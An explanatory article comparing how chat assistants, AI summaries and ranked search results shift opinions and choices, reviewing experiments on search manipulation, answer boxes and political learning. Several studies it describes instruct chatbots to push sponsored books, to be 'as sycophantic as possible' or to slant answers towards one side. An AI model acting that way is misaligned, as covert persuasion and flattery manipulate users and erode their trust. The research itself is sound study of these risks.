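# Persuasion by conversational AI compared with search results and link lists

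## What differs between a chat answer and a list of links?

A chat assistant, or chatbot, is a computer system that answers questions in written prose and takes follow-up questions. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce new text. OpenAI's ChatGPT is a widely used example. People now ask chatbots many questions that they used to type into a search engine such as Google, including questions about politics, health and what to buy. A search engine traditionally returns a link list, a ranked page of results from which the user chooses what to open.

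OpenAI said in November 2026 that ChatGPT handled about a fifth as many searches as Google, not counting requests it answers without searching the web. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) cite that figure in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* but say the source of the Google number is unclear. They also note that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the EU's Digital Services Act in August 2026.

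*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes a move from navigation, where people choose among sources, to synthesis, where they read one answer in one voice. A system that writes the answer could in principle do more to influence what the reader concludes or buys than one that lists links. Experiments on whether this happens in practice can seem to conflict, partly because the researchers compared different things.

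### One question, two systems

Suppose a resident wants to know whether the city should ban bottled water.

A search engine matches the question against its index of web pages, ranks the matches and shows a title and a short extract for each. The resident might see an environmental group's page, a statement from the bottling industry, a news story about a town that tried a ban, and a council paper. The resident then decides which pages to open and how far to believe each publisher. The ranking influences those choices, because some page has to come first, but the resident can still see that the sources disagree and who published each one. A resident who already favours the ban can open only the pages that support it, a habit known as selective exposure.

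A chat assistant can answer the same question from what its model learned in training, or it can look things up first. Shi and colleagues reserve the term "AI search" for systems that retrieve web pages and then write an answer grounded in them, and they point out that only some ChatGPT sessions involve retrieval. Questions about a live council proposal may need retrieval, since training alone cannot supply a page that appeared last week. In a typical retrieval design, the software finds passages close in meaning to the question and passes them to the model, which writes a single text. Some arguments drop out in this process, and the text presents the rest in a certain order and tone, perhaps with a verdict.

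The resident can then ask what happens when a flood contaminates the tap water. The chatbot's next answer addresses that worry directly, whereas with a search engine the resident would need to enter a new query. The resident's wording may also reveal a leaning, and the chatbot can adapt later answers to it.

AI summaries fall between chat answers and lists of links. They are machine-written answers on a search page, usually above the links, and Google calls its version AI Overviews. According to *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), the main contrast is that people choose to go to a chatbot, while a summary appears automatically for queries they were typing anyway. People click the links less often when a summary is present. Aral and colleagues ran the same queries in 2024 and 2025, and the share returning an AI Overview in the United States rose from 42% to 67%.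 Across the countries they studied in 2025, questions brought up a summary 60% of the time, while searches for a particular website did so only 12% of the time. The bottled-water question is therefore the kind most likely to get a summary.

AI summaries in search are also becoming harder to separate from chat. Kerns (2026), in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, reported in August that some AI Overviews on desktop now open fully expanded, with an "Ask anything" box that leads into AI Mode, Google's conversational search. In October, Budaraju (2026), writing for Google in *More ways to connect with the web from Search*, announced clearer links and more context about sources in both products. A summary can thus serve as a short introduction to the links or as the start of a chat, depending on what the user does next.

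### Format, content and intent

If the resident leaves the chat more in favour of a ban than a neighbour who used search, at least three things could explain the difference. One is format, since the assistant offers prose and dialogue instead of a list. Another is content, if the assistant happened to select more arguments for the ban than the neighbour found. The third is intent, meaning only that someone instructed the system to persuade. In an everyday comparison of ChatGPT with Google, at least format and content differ at the same time. Experiments can separate these causes, with varying success.

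To isolate the effect of format, researchers give chat users and link-list users the same material. For *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) built a closed collection of 47 documents on each of three American policy disputes, such as whether the government should provide universal health care. In each collection, 18 documents were in support, 20 were opposed and 9 were neutral. Some of the 115 participants searched the documents through a list of links that showed each article's title and first 200 characters. Others put their questions to a chat system that retrieved passages from the same documents and synthesized an answer, with or without references. Everyone had to make at least three queries and then write a short essay.

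This test isolates the effect of format about as well as a working system allows, but not completely. The link list found documents by approximately matching words and the chat system by similarity of meaning, so two people with the same question could receive different documents. The chat system also had to leave things out to summarise, so changing the format changed the content, as it does to some degree whenever a machine writes the answer.

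The effect of content is easier to isolate, because researchers can keep the page fixed and change only the text. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about one of four health topics, including raw milk and water fluoridation. Every page on a topic had the same twelve results, four stressing benefits, four stressing harms and four neutral. Some pages also had a 100-word AI summary covering either only the benefits or only the harms, and the rest had no summary. The summaries contained only information that was already in the results. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who read the benefit version ended up more favourable and those who read the harm version less favourable. Both summary groups saw the same format, so the difference between them comes from which side the summary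 covered. The difference between either group and the people without a summary is harder to interpret, because it combines the effect of that selection with the effect of having a summary.

The clearest example of the effect of intent comes from shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored, without telling the participants. With a conventional search page that moved sponsored books up the ranking, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chat assistant that put sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers kept the same chat interface but told the model to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did. Because the interface stayed the same, the rise from 26.8%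 to 61.2% isolates the effect of intent. The difference between 22.4% and 26.8% mainly reflects format, and is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

Format does sometimes matter, however. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes experiments in which every AI text was meant to persuade British adults on a political issue and only the delivery varied. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than a single written message, which made it 41% more persuasive. The conversations averaged seven turns and probably presented more arguments, so content may account for part of the difference. But dialogue may well have little effect by itself and a much larger one when a system is instructed to persuade. In that case, dialogue and the instruction multiply each other's effects, and no study can assign each a fixed share of the total.

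### What the experiments measure

Persuasion studies use three main outcomes, and a system can affect one without affecting the others.

An attitude is a position on an issue, which researchers usually record as a number. Sharma and colleagues asked participants to rate their attitudes before and after the search, and measured attitude change as the difference between the two ratings. Their six-point scale had no middle option, so participants had to take a side. Xu and colleagues asked only once, after people had seen the page, and used the group without a summary as the baseline.

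Accuracy of belief concerns facts. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with true and false statements on a seven-point scale before and after researching a topic. Beliefs become more accurate when agreement with the true statements rises and agreement with the false ones falls. The resident might learn exactly how many plastic bottles the city recycles and still oppose the ban, which would make their beliefs more accurate without changing their attitude.

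Product choice measures behaviour, specifically which item a person takes. In the book experiment, the benchmark was 20%, the rate at which people choosing at random would pick sponsored titles. Salvi and colleagues also offered each participant a dollar in place of the book to check whether people valued what they had picked. Choices of this kind avoid a weakness of questionnaires, where an answer has no consequences for the person giving it. Stated trust in AI or in search is a separate measure, because people can distrust a tool that still influences them.

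### How to read the results

People who prefer chatbots differ from people who prefer search engines, perhaps in age, politics or patience, so simply comparing the two groups would mix those differences with the effect of the tool. Random assignment solves this by letting chance decide who uses which tool, so the groups start out alike on average. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, randomly assigned people to ChatGPT, Google Search or no outside help. The third group is a control that shows what happens with neither tool, which makes it possible to tell whether chat and search both teach people something or neither does. Luettgau and colleagues also used a control within each person. Everyone researched two of four topics, and the other two showed how much answers change when people simply answer the same questions twice.

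Random assignment has a limit that matters especially for chat, because the user and the chatbot produce the conversation together. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) illustrates this with a therapist and an internet troll assigned to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange and the troll escalates it, so their conversations are very different. The experiment still measures the effect of receiving that chatbot, but it does not by itself measure the effect of rudeness, because the participants' characters helped determine how much rudeness they met. The same caution applies to any claim that chats with more facts or more flattery persuade better, unless the researchers controlled that feature directly.

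When researchers preregister a study, they publish their predictions and planned analysis before they collect the data. This makes it harder to present a chance pattern as a predicted result, and it leaves failed predictions on record. Salvi and colleagues had predicted that more people would keep their book over the dollar after a chat than after a search, but they found no reliable difference.

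A result is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large. A result that isn't significant does not prove that the effect is zero. In the book experiment, chat without persuasion was 4.4 points above search. Given the margins of error around the two figures, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 points lower under chat to about 10 points higher.

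Those points are percentage points, the difference between two percentages. Going from 22.4% to 61.2% is a rise of 38.8 percentage points. It is also correct to call this nearly a tripling, though that kind of description sounds more dramatic when the starting figure is low. Some political studies also use "percentage points" for movement along a scale of agreement from 0 to 100. In those studies, a change of three points means that the average answer moved by three, which doesn't show how many people changed sides.

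Scales differ between studies, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers normally spread. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the benefit summary raised the average attitude by 0.375 points on the six-point scale. One standard deviation was about 1.48 points:

0.375 ÷ 1.48 ≈ 0.25 SD

If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.25 SD raises the share of people above the old midpoint from 50% to about 60%, or roughly ten percentage points. The same shift, modest on average, can look large or small in percentage points depending on the cutoff. If only strong supporters count, say those more than 1.5 SD above the old average, their share rises from about 7% to about 11%.

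### How people combine chat and search

Most experiments give each participant one tool, but outside the laboratory people switch between tools. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *The New Shape of Search*, analysed browsing records from volunteers in the United States and Great Britain in February 2026. They divided the records into sessions, starting a new one after 30 minutes without activity. They then looked at when people used the rest of the web relative to their use of a chat assistant, and did the same for conventional search with the same people.

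| Other web activity in the session | Sessions with a chat assistant | Sessions with search and no assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 19.5% |
| Only afterwards | 10.5% | 17.9% |
| Only beforehand | 18.3% | 9.2% |
| On both sides or in between | 37.1% | 53.5% |

People typically visit web pages after a search, but with chat assistants they tend to visit them beforehand. They had visited web pages before their first message in 45.5% of sessions and did so after the last exchange in 38.9%. The pattern was the same in March. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), an earlier and much smaller source, supports this finding. It tracked 226 American Chrome users in 2025. Where a session moved between search and a chatbot and did not go back, 60% of the moves went from search to the chatbot.

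The exact shares are less reliable than their ordering. Shortening the cut-off from 30 minutes to 15 raises the proportion of chat sessions with no other web activity by about nine percentage points, and that proportion was far higher in the United States than in Britain. Both authors work for Scrunch AI, a company that does not disclose the size of the panel. The records also leave out phone apps, where people probably ask many quick questions, and it is impossible to tell from timestamps whether a search and a chat were about the same subject.

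In about half of the chat sessions, the person had already searched or read something on the web before typing the first message. A resident who asks an assistant about the bottled-water ban may well have just read a council paper or a campaign page, and an experiment that allows only one tool leaves out that earlier reading.

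## How far can a list of links shift opinion?

Link lists also persuade, so a claim that chat persuades more needs a measure of how far a list shifts opinion by itself. Much of the evidence comes from one research group's work on what it calls the search engine manipulation effect, in which people's opinions move towards one side when a search engine puts that side's pages at the top. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson measured the effect in five experiments with 4,556 people in the US and India. Epstein (2023) reprinted their 2015 paper in *America's Digital Shield*, his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee.

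### The same pages in a different order

The first four experiments used the 2010 Australian election, in which Julia Gillard faced Tony Abbott, because Americans would know little about either candidate. Participants read a short biography of each and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to use a mock search engine, which listed 30 real web pages on five screens of six results, before voting again. Every group could open the same pages, but the order differed. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last, a second group saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither.

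In the first experiment, a quarter of the people given biased lists noticed the bias. To mask it in the second, the researchers swapped the fourth result with the twenty-seventh, so that one of the six links on the first screen supported the other candidate, and 15% noticed. In the third, they swapped the third result with the twenty-eighth, and nobody noticed. The fourth experiment repeated that mask online with 2,100 Americans, and 8.6% of those given biased lists showed awareness of the bias. These figures are minimums, because the researchers asked only whether anything about the results had "bothered" people and then looked for words such as "biased" in their comments.

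The fifth experiment took place in India during the 2014 national election. The 2,150 participants had not yet voted and, unlike the Americans, knew the candidates well. Each participant's list favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi, and there was no neutral group.

### What a "37% shift" means

Epstein and Robertson call their main measure vote manipulation power, or VMP. It covers everyone who saw a biased list. If *x* of them chose the favoured candidate before searching and *x′* did so afterwards, then:

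VMP = (x′ − x) ÷ x

In the online American experiment, 317 of the 700 people in the pro-Gillard group supported Gillard before the search, and 384 of the 700 in the pro-Abbott group supported Abbott, so *x* was 701. After the search, the numbers rose to 489 and 472, so *x′* was 961.

(961 − 701) ÷ 701 ≈ 0.371, or 37.1%

Support for the favoured candidate therefore rose from 50.1% to 68.6%. An exact 50/50 split gives the same result, since 50 × 1.371 is about 68.6. A rise of 37 percentage points would have brought support to 87%. The measure is twice the actual gain because it divides that gain by the number of people who already supported the candidate, about half the group.

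The paper's vote counts allow the same conversion for all five experiments:

| Experiment | Favoured candidate's support before | After | Gain in percentage points | VMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no mask | 45.6% | 67.6% | 22.1 | 48.4% |
| San Diego, fourth result swapped | 44.1% | 72.1% | 27.9 | 63.3% |
| San Diego, third result swapped | 44.1% | 60.3% | 16.2 | 36.7% |
| US online, third result swapped | 50.1% | 68.6% | 18.6 | 37.1% |
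| India, real election | 33.9% | 37.4% | 3.6 | 10.6% |

The San Diego experiments had only 102 people each, so the differences between their rows mean little.

In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig objects that VMP adds together two opposite manipulations, when a real search engine could favour only one side at a time. The online American figures support her objection. After the search, Gillard had 69.9% support among people whose list favoured her and 32.6% among those whose list favoured Abbott, a gap of 37 points. Compared with the control group, a favourable list raised support for Gillard by about 16 points and for Abbott by about 21. Epstein and Robertson also describe VMP as the proportion of undecided voters who "can be swayed", but it is roughly double the true proportion. Their formula for the largest winning margin that a biased ranking could produce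 is sounder. Each person who switches takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other, so in a two-way race that starts level, a gain of 18.6 points produces a lead of about 37 among the undecided.

Two other widely quoted figures are weaker. According to the paper's summary, biased rankings can shift undecided voters by "20% or more", but the Indian result was 10.6%. It reaches 19.8% only by excluding the 2.6% of participants who moved against the candidate their list favoured. The second figure, 80%, comes from moderate Republicans in the American online experiment, one of many subgroups the researchers compared. As Zweig points out, anyone who checks enough small groups will find an extreme one by chance.

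### Warnings and alternating results

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the test in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, with 3,600 people and two candidates from the 2015 British election, David Cameron and Ed Miliband. Among the third of participants who saw no warning, the VMP was 39.0%, close to the earlier figure. A banner saying that the rankings favoured a named candidate cut it to 22.1% in another third. Adding a label beside every result to show whom it favoured cut it to 13.8% in the rest. If support began evenly split, the favoured candidate would end up with about 70, 61 and 57 supporters in 100, respectively.

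The detailed labels changed what people read. Clicks and reading time rose around the sixteenth result, where the labels switched from one candidate to the other. The page told people who saw these labels about the bias, yet only 23.4% of them mentioned it when asked if anything had bothered them, so that question can miss many people who have been told about bias.

Among people who saw no warning, the few who noticed the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than the rest, with a VMP of 67.9% against 36.8%. The researchers attribute this to people trusting search rankings so much that they take a one-sided list as a sign that one candidate really is better. That may be right, but people were not randomly assigned to notice the bias, and those who did may have been easier to persuade for other reasons.

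Epstein and colleagues conclude that only alternating the results between candidates eliminated the effect completely. This is true almost by definition, because an alternating list favours neither candidate. Alternation removes the advantage of rank, but the content of the pages can still change opinions. In the earlier American experiment, Gillard gained six points in the control group. Alternation also requires someone to decide which side each page is on, which is harder for most questions than for a two-candidate election.

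### Why position matters

Rank could influence people because they mostly open the top results, or because they give those results more weight for being listed first. The first effect is well documented. Epstein and colleagues cite February 2017 figures in which the first three results drew 62.3% of clicks and the first page drew 88.6%. In the masked experiments, five of the first six results favoured the same candidate, so a person who opened three or four pages could easily have read only one side.

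Epstein's group attributes the second to habit. Most searches are for simple facts, such as the capital of Kentucky, and the right answer reliably appears at the top. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper from the group, argues that people learn from this daily experience to trust high-ranking results, and then extend that trust to questions with no single right answer.

*This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021), an independent, preregistered study, tested whether the order of search results affects opinions. It analysed data from 364 people with mild views on one of five topics, including whether to ban bottled water. Each person saw ten results, five on each side, in an order that ranged from well mixed to all of one side first. How much people changed their minds did not depend on the order. However, the test ignored direction, so moving a point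 towards a ban counted the same as moving a point away. A ranking could therefore have turned people one way instead of the other without affecting the result.

When Draws and colleagues did look at direction, in an unplanned analysis, the most one-sided order seemed to matter. Attitudes rose by 0.50 points on a seven-point scale when the supporting pages came first and fell by 0.17 when the opposing pages did. People also tended to move towards the side whose pages they had opened more. But among the 77 who opened equal numbers from each side, which side the ranking favoured made no detectable difference. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) reports a similar result from an experiment in which a more biased order predicted a larger change of opinion only when people clicked through to the articles.

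Most of the effect therefore seems to come from which pages people open. A biased ranking changes what they read, even when every page remains available.

### One answer above the list, or instead of it

People who get a direct answer don't need to open any links. Google began placing answer boxes above its links in 2014, long before AI summaries. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested such boxes, along with spoken replies like those of Amazon's Alexa, on 1,736 Americans. The researchers wrote the answers to favour one candidate, so the experiments measure the effect of a single one-sided answer, not how one-sided ordinary assistants are.

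In the first experiment, a box declaring Gillard or Abbott "the better candidate" sat above a list with the same bias. The VMP was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People shown the box opened fewer results, an average of 3.35 compared with 4.25.

The second experiment put the answer box above a balanced list, and the vote manipulation power (VMP) was still 38.6%. The box's few sentences moved votes about as far as a biased ranking of 30 pages did in the earlier studies, although only 119 people saw a box. Their ratings of the candidates' likeability and trustworthiness did not shift significantly towards the favoured candidate. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* attributes this to how little the boxes said about the candidates. Some participants may simply have followed the box's advice on a choice that did not matter to them.

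In the third experiment, participants picked questions about Australia's 2019 election and heard answers from a simulated voice assistant instead of seeing a list. When they asked who wanted closer ties with the United States, the assistant named Scott Morrison to some people and Bill Shorten to others, and added that the opponent wanted more trade with Russia and China. One answer produced a VMP of 43.8%, four answers 59.5% and six answers 65.8%. If support started evenly split, a VMP of 65.8% would mean 83 supporters in 100. When the second of six answers favoured the other candidate, the VMP fell to 50.0%, but the share of people who reported bias also fell, from 40.7% to 7.1%.

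So one spoken answer had about the same effect as roughly four minutes spent searching a biased list. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different elections and participants. The list also gave people access to real pages from both sides, while the spoken reply gave them a blunt contrast and no way to check it.

Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) independently tested answer boxes in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*. Each of the 182 participants saw one topic on which they had no strong views: school uniforms, intellectual property or whether obesity is a disease. For each topic, the top of the page had the same four main passages, two for and two against, and the researchers varied which one appeared as the highlighted answer. Attitudes rose by 0.55 points on a seven-point scale when that answer was in favour and fell by 0.28 when it was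 against, a difference of 0.70 SD. Only 17.6% of participants clicked on any result. Because every group saw a highlighted answer, the study does not show how much of this shift an ordinary list would have caused.

### Familiar candidates, firm opinions and rival sources

The effects are largest when people choose between politicians they have barely heard of. In the American online experiment, the VMP was 38.7% among participants who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who knew more. Epstein and Robertson ran the Indian study partly to address this objection. The effect still appeared among voters who knew the candidates, but it was 3.6 percentage points. Zweig puts it at 2% to 4% of all voters, depending on the candidate.

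Epstein and Li (2024) extended the work beyond elections in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* Biased lists increased the number of people choosing the favoured view by 25.0% on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, 30.9% on fracking and 17.8% on whether people are born gay. For artificial intelligence, the share of participants choosing that view rose from 50% to 63%. But the study included only people who said they had no strong beliefs on the subject, and the researchers acknowledge that the effect may be limited to them.

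The lists in these experiments were also far more biased than a search engine's would normally be. Google has denied re-ranking results to manipulate its users, according to Communications of the ACM's *Search Engine Agendas*, and Epstein accepted at the time that there was no evidence that any search company had done so. In the 2023 testimony, Epstein alleged that Google had shifted votes. The experiments cannot settle that dispute because they only measure the effect a biased ranking would have if someone used one.

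Another objection is that participants had one source of information and gave their second answer straight after using it, while real voters also hear from news outlets, campaigns and friends. Epstein and Li reply that a campaign can answer a hostile advertisement with its own, but cannot counter the ranking on a search engine that handles about 92% of searches worldwide. This is a fair point about competition between search engines, but voters still have other influences. The Indian participants were in the middle of a campaign, which may be one reason their opinions shifted so much less. However, they used the biased list only once. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, another paper on biased online content, reports that repeated exposure to the same bias produces larger shifts, so a single session could understate the effect of months of biased results.

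## Do opinions move more after a chat than after a search?

The main experiments comparing an ordinary chat assistant directly with a search engine on public issues have not found that chat changes opinions more. They have not shown that the effects are equal either, because most of the experiments were small and even the largest could not rule out a sizeable difference. The best evidence that chat differs from search is about the questions people ask. In one experiment, people asked a chatbot more one-sided questions than they typed into a search box.

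### The largest comparison

Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, first surveyed 2,499 adults in the four days after the July 2024 general election to find out how many voters use chatbots for politics. Among chatbot users, 32% had asked one about current affairs or politics, equivalent to 13% of all eligible voters. The researchers describe this as information relevant to people's electoral choice, but their question covered any British political issue or current affairs over the previous four weeks, so fewer people had probably consulted a chatbot about their vote. When asked separately which sources they had used to follow UK politics, only 9% picked chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 29% for internet search.

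*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that 15% of American registered voters polled in May planned to get political information from chatbots. This is similar to the earlier British figure, but the two do not show a trend because the British figure is based on what people recalled doing, not what they planned to do.

Of the British respondents who had used chatbots for politics, 47% said the chatbot had influenced their view of the issue. A survey can't show whether a search would have influenced them as much, so Luettgau and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment. They assigned 563 people to internet search and 584 to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral). Each person researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy). Participants rated true statements, such as that housing asylum seekers costs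 the UK more than £8 million a day, and false ones, such as that violent crime had risen by more than 50% since 2010. They also rated political opinions, such as whether prison sentences should be harsher.

Researching a topic made people's beliefs about it more accurate with either tool. On a seven-point scale, average agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points after chat and 0.08 after search, while agreement with false statements fell by 0.18 after chat and 0.10 after search. These raw changes look slightly larger for chat, but the difference is close to zero in the paper's full statistical model, which also uses the topics people did not research. The pattern was similar for all three chatbots.

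People's political opinions also moved after they researched a topic. They agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones, to nearly the same degree with chat as with search. This is the most direct result available on whether chat moves opinions more than search, and it shows that both can change them. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) likewise reports that ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events can shift people's views.

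Chat was a little faster than search: people spent an average of 17.9 minutes on their two topics with a chatbot and 19.8 minutes with search. Luettgau and colleagues estimate that chat took 6–10% less time. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reviews comparisons on other kinds of task and describes a similar pattern of equal performance with less effort. In one of those comparisons, people felt more successful with Bing Chat than with Bing Search, although they did no better.

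### What "no difference found" establishes

According to the title of Luettgau and colleagues' paper, conversational AI increases political knowledge "as effectively as" search. The UK AI Security Institute's own summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, uses the looser phrase "to roughly the same extent", which fits the evidence better.

The researchers decided in advance that any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 would count as negligible. These numbers are on the scale of their statistical model, not the seven-point scale. They estimated the difference in learning at 0.02 in favour of chat, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. They noted that this interval "fully encloses" the negligible range and took that as further support for finding no difference.

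That reasoning is backwards. A difference is shown to be negligible only if the whole interval fits inside the zone, because then every plausible value is too small to matter. Here the interval extends beyond the zone on both sides, so the difference could be negligible or large enough to matter in either direction.

The effect of research itself gives a sense of how much larger. Averaged over the two tools, research improved the accuracy of beliefs by 0.26 on the same scale. If the true difference were at the top of the interval, the effects would be:

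Chat: 0.26 + 0.065 = 0.325

Search: 0.26 − 0.065 = 0.195

At the top of the interval, chat would have taught people about two-thirds more than search, and at the bottom about 30% less. The result for political opinions is even less precise. The average shift was 0.23 and the estimated difference 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.16. By the same arithmetic, chat could have moved opinions anywhere from about 60% as far as search to twice as far.

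Values near the middle of the interval are more likely than these extremes. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is roughly a 60% chance that the true difference in learning is negligible, a 30% chance that chat is better by more than a negligible amount, and a 10% chance that search is better by more than a negligible amount. Near-equality is therefore the best guess, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Because an interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, fitting this one inside the negligible zone would take about five times as many people, even if the estimate were exactly zero.

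The researchers also compared versions of their statistical model that included the tool each person had used with one that ignored it. They scored each version with the widely applicable information criterion, a measure of how well a model is likely to predict new answers. Including the tool did not improve the score, so knowing whether a person used chat or search helps very little in predicting how that person will rate a statement. But people's ratings vary for many other reasons, so a modest average difference between the tools would barely improve the predictions. The comparison therefore supports choosing the simpler model, but it does not rule out any of the differences within the interval.

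Taylor and Richey independently found a similar pattern for learning. In their two American experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety, people using ChatGPT learned more than people with no help. Compared with people using Google, they learned about as much and were about as confident in what they had learned. The only advantage Taylor and Richey report for ChatGPT over Google is better comprehension.

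### When the chatbot had instructions

In a follow-up with 1,711 people (2,858 across both experiments), Luettgau and colleagues compared ordinary GPT-4o with versions given special instructions. One version received a list of the user's beliefs and was told to be "as sycophantic as possible". Another was told to persuade the user of a randomly chosen side of the issue, using only accurate information.

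The instructions made no detectable difference to the accuracy of people's beliefs (estimate 0.03, interval −0.06 to 0.12). The chatbots may still have persuaded people, because a chatbot limited to true facts can push someone towards one side of an argument without changing how accurate their beliefs are.

The researchers also report no difference in political opinions, but their analysis was poorly suited to finding one. About half of the persuasive chatbots would have argued for the progressive side and half for the conservative side, but the analysis recorded whether a chatbot had special instructions, not which side it took. If everyone had moved towards their own chatbot's side, the changes would largely have cancelled out in the average. The sycophantic version has the same problem because it would have encouraged progressives and conservatives in opposite directions. Experiments designed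 to measure persuasion, such as those in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, track each person's attitude on the specific issue the AI argued about, and they find that people's attitudes shift.

### Do people ask chatbots more one-sided questions?

Sharma and colleagues reached a more worrying conclusion a year earlier, in the experiment that gave chat and link-list users the same 47 documents. They measured selective exposure in the questions people asked, sorting all 391 queries by hand by whether each favoured the person's existing view, went against it or did neither. Each person's score was the percentage of their queries in favour minus the percentage against. A supporter of federal funding for sanctuary cities (which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement) would score 100 by asking only about the benefits of that funding.

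The average score was 1.5 with the link list, 15.0 with the chatbot and 16.2 with a chatbot that cited its sources. People made only three or four queries each, so the difference is about one extra confirming question for every two people. The researchers suggest that conversation encourages people to express opinions. For example, one participant began a question about student debt by calling American college "disgusting overpriced and greedy", wording few people would use in a search query.

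The evidence that these questions changed anyone's mind is weaker. Attitudes hardly moved in any group, and chat users' essays were no more one-sided than those of link-list users. Afterwards, everyone read two new articles, one on each side. On a five-point scale, chat users agreed with the article on their own side by about 1.8 points more than with the other, compared with 0.8 points for link-list users.

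Sharma and colleagues interpret that gap as a sign of polarisation, meaning that people had moved further towards the side they already favoured. If so, it is odd that people's own attitude ratings did not show it. The attitude scale may have been too coarse, and with only 40 people using the link list and 75 using chat, the experiment could not have ruled out a difference in attitude change of about 0.3 points in either direction. Participants also rated the articles only once, at the end. The researchers adjusted for people's earlier attitudes, but the groups could still have differed before the search in how they would have reacted to such articles.

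Another reason for caution is that link-list users can be selective a second time, when they choose which results to open. In this experiment, they opened an average of 4.5 articles that supported their view and 3.3 that opposed it, so about 58% of the one-sided articles they opened were on their own side. The gap between supporting and opposing articles was roughly 15 percentage points, close to the gap in the chat users' questions. The two gaps are not strictly comparable, since the article figure leaves out neutral articles. But they suggest that people may be about as selective with either tool, and that with chat the selection happens in the questions they ask instead of the results they open.

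The wording of a query can determine what information comes back. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) randomly assigned people one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Some people ran their query on Google, and others, in a later experiment, read ChatGPT's answer to it. The table shows the resulting difference in beliefs between the two query groups, in standard deviations.

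| Topic | Google | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Future gas prices | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 0.29 | 0.53 |

The ChatGPT answers mentioned the opposing view, but the wording of the query still mattered, though not consistently more for one tool than the other. The columns are only loosely comparable because the participants were different and the ChatGPT group read a single prepared answer instead of having a conversation.

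In another experiment by Leung and Urminsky, 793 people each wrote a question about how age affects mental abilities. A chatbot gave half of them the most relevant answer and the other half a balanced answer covering several perspectives. People who read the balanced answer ended up with more positive beliefs about ageing, and the two groups rated their answers equally useful. A chatbot can therefore give a balanced answer to a one-sided question. This may explain why the extra confirming questions in the first experiment by Sharma and colleagues had so little effect on attitudes, since their chatbot drew on a balanced set of documents and had instructions to stay neutral.

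### Chatbots that share or oppose the user's view

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave 148 new people a chatbot biased either towards or against the view they already held. To create the bias, the researchers removed documents supporting the other side, kept the favourable and neutral ones, and instructed the model to lean the same way. They compared these people with the 75 who had used the neutral chatbots in the first experiment. The total of 223 people matches the paper's breakdown by group, but its introduction gives 213.

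The table compares the results with those for the link list. In every row, a higher number means people favoured their original side more.

| Measure | Link list | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot sharing the user's view | Chatbot opposing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries for own side minus queries against (percentage points) | 1.5 | 15.6 | 42.9 | 12.3 |
| Attitude change towards own side (six-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
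| Essay sentences for own side minus sentences against (percentage points) | 35.4 | 34.8 | 51.7 | 15.6 |
| Extra agreement with the article on own side (five-point scale) | 0.80 | 1.84 | 2.44 | 1.51 |

People asked far more one-sided questions when the chatbot shared their views. This was also the only condition in either experiment in which attitudes moved noticeably, by about a quarter of a point, though the difference from the neutral chatbot was not quite statistically significant. The opposing chatbot made people's essays more balanced but did not move their attitudes towards the other side. Disagreeing with users may therefore do little to counteract selective exposure, at least in a single short session.

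People were also poor at noticing bias in their favour. On a scale where higher scores meant that the system seemed to lean their way, they rated the agreeing chatbot 3.28 and the neutral one 3.05, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They rated the opposing chatbot 2.64, so bias against them was easier to detect.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a comparison of chat with search. It had no biased link list, and Epstein's experiments show that such lists can also change people's opinions, so the results don't separate the effect of conversation from that of the slanted material. The researchers also reused their earlier neutral group, so they did not randomly assign people between the neutral chatbot and the biased ones.

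### A newer chatbot on familiar debates

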